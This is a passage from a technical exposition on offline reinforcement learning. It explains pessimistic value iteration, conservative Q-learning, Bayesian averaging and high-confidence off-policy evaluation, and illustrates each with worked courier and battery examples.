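Completeness is harder to check, and Steier says it can rarely be checked in practice. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) add in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that completeness restricts how the environment behaves, so a more expressive function class doesn't guarantee it. A full table does guarantee completeness because it contains every possible function of the states and actions.

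| Condition | Can the log test it? | How | If the question stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largely | Count records of each action in each group of similar states, and compare with what the policy would do | Forbid rarely recorded actions, collect more data, or report the trivial bound |
| Realisability | It can refute but not confirm it | Compare predictions for the behaviour policy with returns from held-out runs | Use a table for well-covered states, or subtract a justified margin for model error |
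| Completeness | It can refute but not confirm it | Fit a much richer model to the bootstrapped targets and look for a clear improvement | Use returns from complete runs instead of bootstrapping |
| Independent runs | Partly | Look for runs that share a courier, a day or a site | Treat each courier, day or site as one observation |
| No hidden confounding | No | Find out how people or programs chose the logged actions | Randomise some decisions, or use a worst-case bound |
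| Stable environment | Only for the past | Compare early records with late ones | Subtract a margin for change, keep monitoring, and set a date for recomputing the bound |
| Known limits on losses | No | Derive the limits from how the task defines rewards | State the assumed worst loss beside the bound, or withhold the bound |

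## Computing a lower bound while learning a policy

A program that learns a policy from a log can account for uneven coverage by subtracting a measure of uncertainty from each value estimate and choosing the action with the highest result. Researchers call this pessimism. If the program subtracts enough, the final value estimate is also a lower bound on the learned policy's expected return.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. A log contains 400 trials of one action, with an average reward of 0.5, and four trials of another, with an average of 0.9. For both bounds to hold together with a probability of 95 per cent, we can allow each a failure rate of 2.5 per cent:

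$$L(a) = \bar r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

Here $\bar r(a)$ is the average reward and $n(a)$ is the number of trials. The margin is 0.07 for the first action and 0.68 for the second, so the lower bounds are 0.43 and 0.22. A pessimistic program picks the first action, although the second has the higher average.

Both bounds hold at the same time, so the bound for the chosen action holds whichever action the program picks. In the example with ten equal options, the bound failed 22 per cent of the time after someone chose the option with the highest average. The same approach reduces that rate to 2.5 per cent by subtracting 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. The margin grows slowly as actions are added. For a given number of trials, it is 64 per cent larger with 1,000 actions than with two.

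### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this idea to tasks with several steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, assumes a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. It works backwards from the end, where the remaining value $\hat V_{H+1}$ is 0. At each step $h$, from the last to the first, the program does the following:

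1. For every state and action, it estimates the Bellman update, $B_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')]$, from the log. Call the estimate $\hat B_h(s,a)$.
2. It subtracts an uncertainty term, $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. It clips the result to between 0 and $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay. This gives $\hat Q_h(s,a)$.
4. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. This is the learned policy $\hat\pi$ for step $h$.
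5. It stores the value of that action as $\hat V_h(s)$ and moves to the step before.

The uncertainty term is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. It covers the estimation error if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat B_h(s,a) - B_h(s,a)| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for every state, action and step at once.

Whenever this holds, $\hat V_h(s)$ is no higher than the learned policy's true value at any state or step. The proof is by induction, in the same order as the algorithm. After the last step, both values are 0. Now suppose the claim is true for step $h+1$. Then for every state and action at step $h$,

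$$\hat B_h(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a) \;\le\; B_h(s,a) \;\le\; Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$$

The first inequality holds because $\Gamma_h$ is at least as large as the error. The second holds because $B_h$ adds the expected reward to $\hat V_{h+1}$, which is no higher than the policy's true value from step $h+1$ on. Clipping at the top only lowers the estimate. Clipping at the bottom raises negative estimates to 0, which is still no higher than the true value because rewards are never negative. So $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ is at most $Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ for every action, including the one the program chooses, and the claim holds for step $h$ too.

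The program still takes a maximum at every step, but this no longer causes overestimation, because the inequality holds for all actions before the program chooses among them. If rewards can be negative, the lower clipping limit has to be the lowest possible return instead of 0.

### A pessimistic courier

The delivery firm's log of 1,000 shifts can illustrate the penalty's effect. It contains 300 deliveries on a charged battery, 650 on a low one, 50 shifts spent charging a low battery and none spent charging a full one. Suppose the courier has a low battery and two shifts left. The program is given how each action changes the battery and that a shift earns between 0 and 20 points, but not that charging earns nothing. Suppose also that the averages in the log equal the true ones. The discount factor is 0.5 as before, which leaves the proof unchanged.

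For 95 per cent joint confidence over four combinations of state and action, with errors possible in both directions, the penalty is $20\sqrt{\ln(8/0.05)/(2n)}$.

| Shifts left | Battery | Action | Estimate | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charged | Deliver | 12.00 | 1.84 | 10.16 |
| 1 | Charged | Charge | No records | – | 0 |
| 1 | Low | Deliver | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | Low | Charge | 0 | 4.51 | 0 |
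| 2 | Low | Deliver | 3 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 3.88 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| 2 | Low | Charge | 0.5 × 10.16 = 5.08 | 4.51 | 0.57 |

The program delivers twice, which guarantees at least 2.63 and earns 4.5 on average. The bound is still valid because the unrecorded action gets a value of 0, the lowest possible. But charging first would earn 6. The program's estimates are exactly right, but it chooses the worse action because the log has only 50 records of charging. With about 170 records, it would choose correctly.

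### The limit on lost performance

Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how much this caution can cost. If $\Gamma$ covers the error, then from any starting state

$$V_1^* - V_1^{\hat\pi} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The 2 arises because the estimate for the best policy's action at a state can already be too low by $\Gamma_h$ before the program subtracts another $\Gamma_h$, so $\hat Q_h$ is at most $2\Gamma_h$ below $B_h$. The action the program chooses has an estimate at least as high. Each step along the best policy's path therefore adds at most $2\Gamma_h$ to the gap between $V^*$ and $\hat V$. The learned policy earns at least $\hat V$, so it falls short of $V^*$ by no more than this gap.

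The lower bound requires only that estimates be at most $\Gamma$ too high, but the limit on the loss also requires that they be at most $\Gamma$ too low. In the first example, accounting for errors in both directions would reduce the second action's bound from 0.22 to 0.16.

The sum includes only the states and actions that the best policy visits, so poor coverage elsewhere doesn't raise the limit. The theorem requires no minimum coverage and allows the policy that gathers the data to change during collection. But rewards and next states must follow the task's probabilities given the recorded state and action, so the theorem doesn't apply to data with hidden confounding.

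For the courier, the limit is about 10.9 and the actual loss is 1.5, but computing that limit requires knowing the best policy. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, run a second version of the algorithm that adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. The two runs give upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, and the gap between them limits the loss. The method assumes full coverage, which the courier's data lack. If untried actions are set to the highest possible value, the courier's upper bound is 14.5, so the firm would know only that the best policy earns between 2.6 and 14.5.

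#### How large the penalty has to be

When values are stored in a table, the penalty depends on how often each state and action appears in the data. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per run and $n$ is the number of records of that state and action at that step. With $S$ states and a concentrability ratio of $C$ for the best policy, the resulting loss after $N$ runs is at most of order $\sqrt{H^4SC/N}$. For ten steps, 100 states and a ratio of 2, this bound falls to 1 after about two million runs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

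For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume a linear task, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. Their penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log's records at step $h$. The square root is large for actions whose features are unusual in the log. With a table it reduces to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

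The factor $\beta$ is proportional to $dH$ times a logarithmic term. Part of it accounts for reusing data, because the records that produced $\hat V_{h+1}$ also serve to estimate its update at step $h$, so the errors can be correlated. Splitting the dataset into $H$ parts and using a different one for each step reduces the $d$ in this factor to $\sqrt d$. However, each step then has fewer runs, which raises the square root by a factor of about $\sqrt H$. By this arithmetic, splitting helps only if there are more features than steps.

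No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a linear task and a log for which the expected ratio of the loss to the sum of these square roots is at least a fixed constant. Their limit on the loss is higher by a factor of order $\beta$, which includes the number of features times the number of steps, or 80 for eight features and ten steps.

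Che lists this among the few positive results for a log that covers a single policy. It depends heavily on a property that the linear assumption provides and few function classes have. The Bellman update of any function is linear in the features, even if the program has subtracted a penalty from that function and clipped it.

### Conservative Q-Learning

A neural network has no record count for each state and action, so a program can't compute $\Gamma$ from a simple formula. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the penalty into training instead. At each round, their method, CQL, minimises

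$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the log and $y$ the usual bootstrapped target. The first term lowers the values of actions that the current policy would take in logged states. The second raises the values of logged actions, and the third is the ordinary training error. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler version leaves out the second term.

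With a table, setting the derivative to zero shows exactly what this does. If $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the share of the records at state $s$ that contain action $a$, then

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $y(s,a)$ is now the average target. Take the policy of always charging a low battery. Charging makes up one in 14 of the low-battery records, so each update lowers its value by $13\alpha$. The policy never delivers on a low battery, and the value of doing so rises by $\alpha$. This estimate can therefore be too high, but it doesn't enter the policy's own value.

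Kumar and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each version:

- The simpler version, with a large enough $\alpha$, gives a lower bound for every action at every state in the log.
- The full version gives a lower bound only for the average over the policy's actions at each state in the log. It needn't hold for individual actions, but it is tighter.

For the full version, the average penalty at a state is $\alpha D(s)$, with

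$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as Pearson's chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The theorem requires

$$\alpha > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\,D(s)}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of records at state $s$ and the constant $C$ depends on how much rewards and transitions vary.

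If the policy chooses actions at some state in the same proportions as the logged data, $D(s)$ is 0 and the penalty vanishes. The estimate there still contains sampling error, so no finite $\alpha$ meets this condition.

The required penalty is also very large in long tasks. If every state has $n$ records, the penalty lowers the value by at least $CR_{\max}/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt n)$ over all steps. With 100 records per state, a discount factor of 0.99, and both $C$ and $R_{\max}$ equal to 1, this minimum is 1,000, although no true value can exceed 100. Reducing that minimum to 10 would take a million records per state.

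The derivation also assumes that the log contains every action at every state it covers, which isn't true of logs with poor coverage. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and some networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. They give a further theorem for a policy that changes slowly during training, but state it only for the case without sampling error.

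#### Proportions instead of counts

CQL's penalty depends on each action's share of the records in a state, so extra data can increase it. Suppose an expert always takes the best of ten actions in some state, and the log contains 100 records of the expert's choices there. A policy that copies the expert gets no penalty. If someone adds 900 records of actions chosen at random in that state, about 90 of them contain the best action. The log then has about 190 records of the best action, nearly twice as many as before, but they make up only about 19 per cent of the total. The penalty rises from 0 to about $4.3\alpha$, while a penalty based on counts would shrink by more than a quarter.

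The results on simulated robots fit this account. "Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning" varied the share of random data in two logs that also contained expert data, and CQL's performance fell as that share rose. CQL still did far better than its competitors on such mixed logs. Kumar and colleagues report that CQL scored 93, 91 and 111 on three robots, where 100 is roughly an expert's score, while the best of five other methods scored 53, 3 and 11. On data from a single policy, CQL's advantage was small, and some other methods scored slightly higher.

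### Pessimism at the start state

Penalizing uncertainty at every state can make the lower bound on a policy's return much lower than it needs to be. Suppose a task leads from its start to state A or state B with equal probability, with no reward or discounting on the way. Two value functions fit the logged data equally well. One gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 4, and the other reverses these values. Both give the start a value of 7, but taking the lower value at each state gives 4 for both A and B, and therefore a bound of 4 for the start.

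Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the pessimism only at the start. For each candidate policy $\pi$, they keep the set $F_\pi$ of functions whose apparent Bellman error on the log is below a threshold. The lowest start value in that set is the policy's lower bound, and the program chooses the policy with the highest one:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi)$$

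If the true value function of every candidate policy passes the test, the lower bound holds for all the policies at once, including the one the program picks, so the selection again causes no bias.

The main advantage is a weaker requirement on the function class. Methods that subtract a penalty at every state have to represent the Bellman updates of penalised values, which usually fall outside the class unless the task is linear. Xie and colleagues don't subtract a penalty from any function, so ordinary realisability and completeness for the candidate policies are enough. They also don't need to estimate the behaviour policy. For linear tasks with few actions, their method requires fewer records than Jin and colleagues' method by a factor of order $d$.

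Their program competes with any candidate policy that the log covers, even if the log covers no others. The counterexample of Liu, Snyder and Wei, in which covering the best policy was not enough, doesn't apply because its class contained the optimal value function but not the value functions and targets of every candidate policy. The program requires a class that contains all of these, which is still demanding if there are many candidates.

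Xie and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of Bellman error under the policy to Bellman error on the logged data. This ratio never exceeds the concentrability ratio and can be much smaller, because it treats two actions as the same if every function in the class gives them the same value.

The weak point is the threshold. With a class that contains the exact value functions, it is

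$$\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2}{n}\,\log\frac{|F|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

where $|F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of functions and policies and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. For a million of each, a million records, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.43 at 95 per cent confidence. A function with a typical Bellman error of 0.65 could pass, and with a coverage ratio of 1 its start value could be wrong by roughly 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The constant comes from the proof and is probably larger than it has to be, but a smaller one would need its own justification.

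If the class is only approximately right, the threshold also has to include the approximation error, which is usually unknown. Searching over all policies and functions is also too slow to be practical. Xie and colleagues offer a faster version with somewhat weaker guarantees.

### Penalties in practice

Practical systems rarely use the penalties that the theorems call for. Kumar and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ automatically during training for robots and use fixed values for Atari games. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) recommends a heavier penalty if the behaviour policy was good or the log covers only a small part of the problem. These are sensible rules for finding a good policy, but they don't tie the penalty to a failure rate.

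Fakoor and colleagues also penalise an action only if its estimated value exceeds that of the logged action in the same state. They deliberately ignore errors that raise the estimates for all actions equally, so their method's value estimates are unsuitable for comparing with a threshold.

#### Ensemble spread

Many programs train several networks and use their disagreement as $\Gamma$. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes subtracting a multiple of this disagreement from the reward as common practice. In the paper's test with two actions, disagreement was about ten times as large for the action with no records as for the well-recorded one. Disagreement can therefore indicate which estimates are based on little data. But a lower bound depends on the size of the error, which disagreement can greatly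 understate.

The spread between the networks' estimates doesn't reflect errors they share. Suppose each network's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The spread is then $\sqrt{0.1}\,\sigma$, or $0.32\sigma$, however many networks there are, while the average of a large ensemble has an error with a standard deviation of $0.95\sigma$. If the program subtracts twice the spread from the average, the result exceeds the true value 25 per cent of the time for an action chosen in advance. If the program knew the standard deviation of the average's error from an independent source and subtracted twice that instead, the result would exceed the true value 2.3 per cent of the time.

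Another approach takes a weighted average of the ensemble's lowest and highest estimates. Fakoor and colleagues call this a lower confidence bound if the lowest estimate gets more than half the weight. With two networks, independent normal errors and a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, the average exceeds the true value 35 per cent of the time. Giving the lower estimate all the weight reduces this to 25 per cent, which is still much too high for a confidence bound.

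#### Tests of the claimed bounds

Kumar and colleagues checked whether CQL's values are lower bounds. They trained policies on three logs from Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, and subtracted each policy's actual discounted return from its average predicted value. A lower bound should give a negative difference. They ran the same test on ensembles that use the lowest of their estimates, and on BEAR, a method that keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

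| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, full version | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL, simpler version | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| Lowest of 2 estimates | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 estimates | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |

CQL's average value estimate was below the actual return on all three logs, and the full version's estimate was closer to the return, as the theorems imply. The lowest estimate from 20 networks, which share their errors, was still thousands of points too high, so taking the minimum evidently didn't produce a lower bound here.

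Three successes on one simulated robot are too few to estimate the failure rate well. A method that failed half the time would still pass three independent tests one time in eight. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 tests without a failure, each with a new log and a newly trained policy. Each test also checks only an average over states, not each state.

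It is therefore safer to choose a policy using practical pessimism, then compute the reported bound from records not used in training. The policy is fixed by then, so the bound only has to hold for that policy instead of every policy the program might have chosen.

### Averaging instead of penalising

Pessimism rejects an action that might be bad even if it is probably good. Bayesian methods correct the bias from selection without a blanket penalty of this kind. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true values, and update it with the data. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse is to rank options by the resulting averages. In a simple version, the prior counts as $k$ imagined trials with an average of $m$, and the estimate for an option with $n$ real trials becomes

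$$\frac{n\,\bar r + k\,m}{n+k}$$

Estimates based on few trials move most of the way to $m$, while those based on many hardly change.

The strongest argument for this is that choosing the option with the highest estimate then causes no overestimation, however many options there are. Each option's estimate equals its expected true value given the data. Because the choice depends only on the data, this is also true of the chosen option. A program therefore doesn't need a larger margin when there are more options, or a second set of trials.

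The argument assumes that the true values follow the prior. Suppose the ten options have true values that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the standard error of their averages. The correct adjustment then halves each average. Over many repetitions, the highest average has a mean of 2.18, and the adjusted estimate and true value of that option both have a mean of 1.09. But if all ten options are worth 0, the halved estimate is still too high by a mean of 0.77.

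The prior can also decide which action looks best. Take the actions with 400 trials averaging 0.5 and four trials averaging 0.9:

| Prior | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 imagined trials averaging 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 20 imagined trials averaging 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

With the first prior, the program picks the second action, which the pessimistic program rejected. If that prior is right, the pessimistic program loses 0.27 on average. With the second prior, both programs pick the first action.

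#### When trying the unknown pays

Ni and colleagues make the case for averaging in tasks where the program can keep learning after deployment. A conservative program looks for the policy that does best in the worst environment consistent with the log. Theirs looks for the policy with the best average over all such environments, weighted by probability:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{m} J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

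Here $m$ is a possible environment and $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in $m$. The policy can depend on what has happened since deployment, so the program can plan to try an action and drop it if the results are bad.

The test has two actions and a log that contains only the first, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough penalty, the conservative program always takes the first action, regardless of the second action's reward. The Bayesian program tries the second action briefly, then settles on the better one. It received slightly less reward than the conservative program when the second action was worse and clearly more when it was better.

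Suppose the program has 100 turns, the first action yields 0.5 points on average, and ten trials are enough to judge the second action. If the second action averages 0.1 points, the program loses 4 points by trying it. If it averages 0.9, the program gains 40. A pessimistic program gives up the possible gain of 40 points to avoid a possible loss of 4. The trade-off is very different if a single bad trial can destroy the robot or injure someone, because the program can't recover by switching back to the first action.

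Removing the penalty also brings back overestimation from bootstrapping. Ni and colleagues control it by training several models of the environment and simulating long runs in them. The value estimate at the end of an $H$-step run has a weight of only $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Their program typically simulates between 64 and 512 steps, and versions limited to short runs failed because of severe overestimation.

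Small errors in the model accumulate over long simulations, so the program stops a run when the models' predictions of the next step differ too much. It still uses ensemble spread, but as a stopping rule instead of a penalty.

The method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods across 33 benchmark logs and set new records on seven. In the more realistic tasks, it did best on low-quality logs and on medium-quality logs with moderate coverage. This is good evidence that a learner doesn't always need a penalty to find a good policy.

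An average over possible environments can easily be higher than the return in the actual one, so it doesn't establish a lower bound, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that it does. A Bayesian program could report a low percentile instead. If its prior spreads an action's value evenly between 0 and 1, and it has no records of the action, the fifth percentile is 0.05. This figure is at or below the true value in 95 per cent of environments drawn from the prior, but it is always too high in an environment where the action always gives a return of 0.

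## Bounding the value of a policy already chosen

Once a policy is fixed, the most direct way to bound its value is to run it and record its returns.

### Running the policy

Suppose every return lies between 0 and 100. A tester runs the policy $n$ times, independently, from the starting states it will meet in use. If the average return is $\bar G$, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

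$$V_\pi \ge \bar G - 100\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $V_\pi$ is the policy's value averaged over those starting states. For a margin of 5 at 95 per cent confidence, we set the subtracted term to 5 and $\delta$ to 0.05, then solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{100^2\,\ln 20}{2\times 5^2} = 599.1$$

The tester therefore needs 600 runs. If they average 83, the lower bound is 78. Other margins and confidence levels need these numbers of runs:

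| Confidence | Margin 10 | Margin 5 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 600 | 14,979 |
| 99% | 231 | 922 | 23,026 |
| 99.9% | 346 | 1,382 | 34,539 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes little more than twice as many runs, but cutting the margin from 5 to 1 takes 25 times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible returns, so it gives no credit for returns that vary little. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that also uses the sample standard deviation $s$. For returns between 0 and $b$, its lower bound is

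$$\bar G - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

If the standard deviation is 15, then 600 runs give a margin of 3.1 instead of 5, and about 320 runs are enough for a margin of 5.

The tester has to fix the policy and the number of runs in advance. A tester who recomputes the bound after every ten runs and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to get lucky, so the bound fails more often than the stated 5 per cent. The test conditions also have to match those of later use, because runs in a simulator bound the policy's value only in that simulator.

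Even a valid bound of this kind applies only to the average return. If the lower bound is 78 on a scale from 0 to 100, up to 22 per cent of runs could still return 0.

### Reweighting logged runs

Some policies are too dangerous or expensive to run untested. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of such a policy from data gathered by another, and its basic tool is the importance weight. For a logged run with $T$ decisions, the weight is

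$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\mu(a\mid s)$ is now the probability with which the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A run that the new policy would produce twice as often as the behaviour policy gets a weight of 2. The tester multiplies each return by its weight and averages the results.

Over many logs, this average is correct. Let $P_\mu(\tau)$ and $P_\pi(\tau)$ be the probabilities that the two policies produce run $\tau$, and $G(\tau)$ its return. Then

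$$\sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = V_\pi$$

The environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities. The tester therefore needs no model of the environment and no class of value functions, so realisability and completeness don't matter. But the tester needs to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and that policy must have some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. The data must also be free of hidden confounding.

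The delivery firm's couriers show how noisy the estimate can be. Suppose they charge a low battery one time in 14, as in the firm's log, and always deliver when the battery is charged. The firm wants to evaluate the policy of charging whenever the battery is low, over runs of four shifts that start with a charged battery. A logged run that matches this policy contains two decisions to charge, so its weight is 14 × 14, or 196. Matching runs have an average return of 12 + 0.25 × 12, or 15. Every other run has a weight of 0.

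If we ignore variation in the rewards, each match in a log of 250 runs adds 196 × 15 ÷ 250, or 11.8, to the firm's estimate. The estimate is 0 for a log with no match, as happens in about 28 per cent of logs, 11.8 for a log with one, and 23.5 for a log with two. These estimates average 15 over many logs, but no single log gives 15.

In those logs every weighted return is 0, so the estimate and its standard error are both 0. The resulting lower bound of 0 is still valid because returns can't be negative. But if the firm were estimating harm, the same result would be dangerous, because more than a quarter of logs would give an estimate of zero expected harm with no apparent uncertainty.

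#### Weights in long runs

If the ratio of probabilities is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is $2^{20}$, or about a million. This happens, for example, if the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step and the new policy always takes the same one. Only about one logged run in a million then matches the new policy. Even a log of $2^{20}$ runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no match.

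Small differences between policies also compound over many steps. Suppose the behaviour policy still tosses a coin, but the new policy takes one of the actions with probability 0.55. Each step multiplies the weight by either 1.1 or 0.9, and the average squared weight after $T$ steps is $1.01^T$. The effective sample size is the number of logged runs divided by this average, and is roughly the number of runs of the new policy that would be equally informative. It is 82 per cent of the number of logged runs when each run has 20 steps, but only 0.7 per cent when each has 500.

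A reward can't depend on later decisions, so the tester can weight each reward by only the decisions made up to that point. The estimate stays correct on average, and early rewards no longer get the largest weights. Alternatively, the tester can divide the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of runs. In the courier example, every log with at least one match then gives an estimate of 15.

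Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns, but it introduces a bias, so the usual inequalities no longer apply directly. For tasks with a single decision, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound that accounts for this bias. On synthetic and real datasets, this bound was tighter than those of the main competing methods, and choosing policies by it gave better results.

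### Capping the weighted returns

Hoeffding's inequality is almost useless for weighted returns because its margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 but weights can reach $2^{20}$, a margin of 0.05 requires about 660 trillion runs.

Thomas and colleagues get round this by capping each weighted return at a threshold $c$. They first rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, so no weighted return is negative and capping can only lower the average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a lower bound on the policy's value. If $Y_i$ is the capped value for run $i$, with sample average $\bar Y$ and sample standard deviation $s_Y$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

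$$V_\pi \ge \bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

This is Maurer and Pontil's inequality with the cap in place of the largest possible value. A high cap makes the last term large, while a low one lowers the average too much. The tester can't try many caps on the same data and report the best result, because that would favour a cap that did well by chance. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the log to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound.

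The lower bound holds even if the behaviour policy never takes some of the new policy's actions. Runs with those actions are missing from the log, so they add nothing to the average. Because returns are rescaled so that none is below 0, leaving these runs out can only lower the estimate. The log may also combine runs from several behaviour policies, as long as the tester knows which policy produced each run.

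Their first experiment used a simplified version of Mountain Car with at most 20 steps. The log contained 100,000 runs of a poor policy, and the task was to find a lower bound for a somewhat different one. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, although values above a billion were possible. Four methods gave these 95 per cent lower bounds:

| Inequality | Lower bound |
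|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, with capping | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil, without capping | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best cap was around 100, which reduces the last term of the formula to about 0.01. Anderson's inequality does fairly well because it depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all runs to come from one behaviour policy.

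The capped bound is only 0.037 below the average, but computing it required 100,000 logged runs. If the tester could run the new policy, Hoeffding's inequality would give the same margin after about 1,100 runs.

A firm that knows its current policy's value can also enter that value in the formula as the bound and solve for the confidence that the new policy is at least as good. Thomas and colleagues were concerned with online advertising, where a bad policy costs money every day it runs. They trained a simulator on data from a large company's website, with two classes of advertisement and 20 decisions per run. When a program chose advertisements at random, only 0.38 per cent of its decisions led to a click. Most runs therefore contained no reward, so an evaluation would need a lot of data even without large weights.

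### Adding a learned model

A learned value function can reduce the noise in a weighted estimate without having to be correct itself. For a task with one decision, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second is a correction, the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged actions.

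Suppose the firm's model estimates the value of charging a low battery at 13, when the true value is 8. If we treat the courier's whole future return as a single outcome, the model's prediction for always charging is 13. One record in 14 contains charging, and each of these records has a weight of 14. Their outcomes average 5 below the prediction, so the correction averages −5 and the estimate averages 8.

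If the firm wrongly believed that couriers charged one time in seven, it would use a weight of 7. The correction would then average only −2.5, leaving the estimate 2.5 too high. If the model were exactly right, the correction would average zero whatever weights the firm used. With enough data, the estimate is therefore accurate if either the weights or the model are correct, which explains the name. If both are even slightly wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate.

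*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the estimate to tasks with many decisions. The tester works backwards through each run, using

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\hat Q(s_t,a) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$. The model has to come from other data, so that its errors are independent of the test runs. If the weights are correct, Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the average over runs, but its range still depends on the largest possible product of ratios. The paper notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that researchers use normal approximations instead.

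A normal approximation treats the error in the average as normally distributed. This is reasonable if many runs contribute to the estimate, but not if one or two large weights dominate it. The effective sample size helps distinguish these cases, but it can be misleadingly high if the log happens to contain no large weights.

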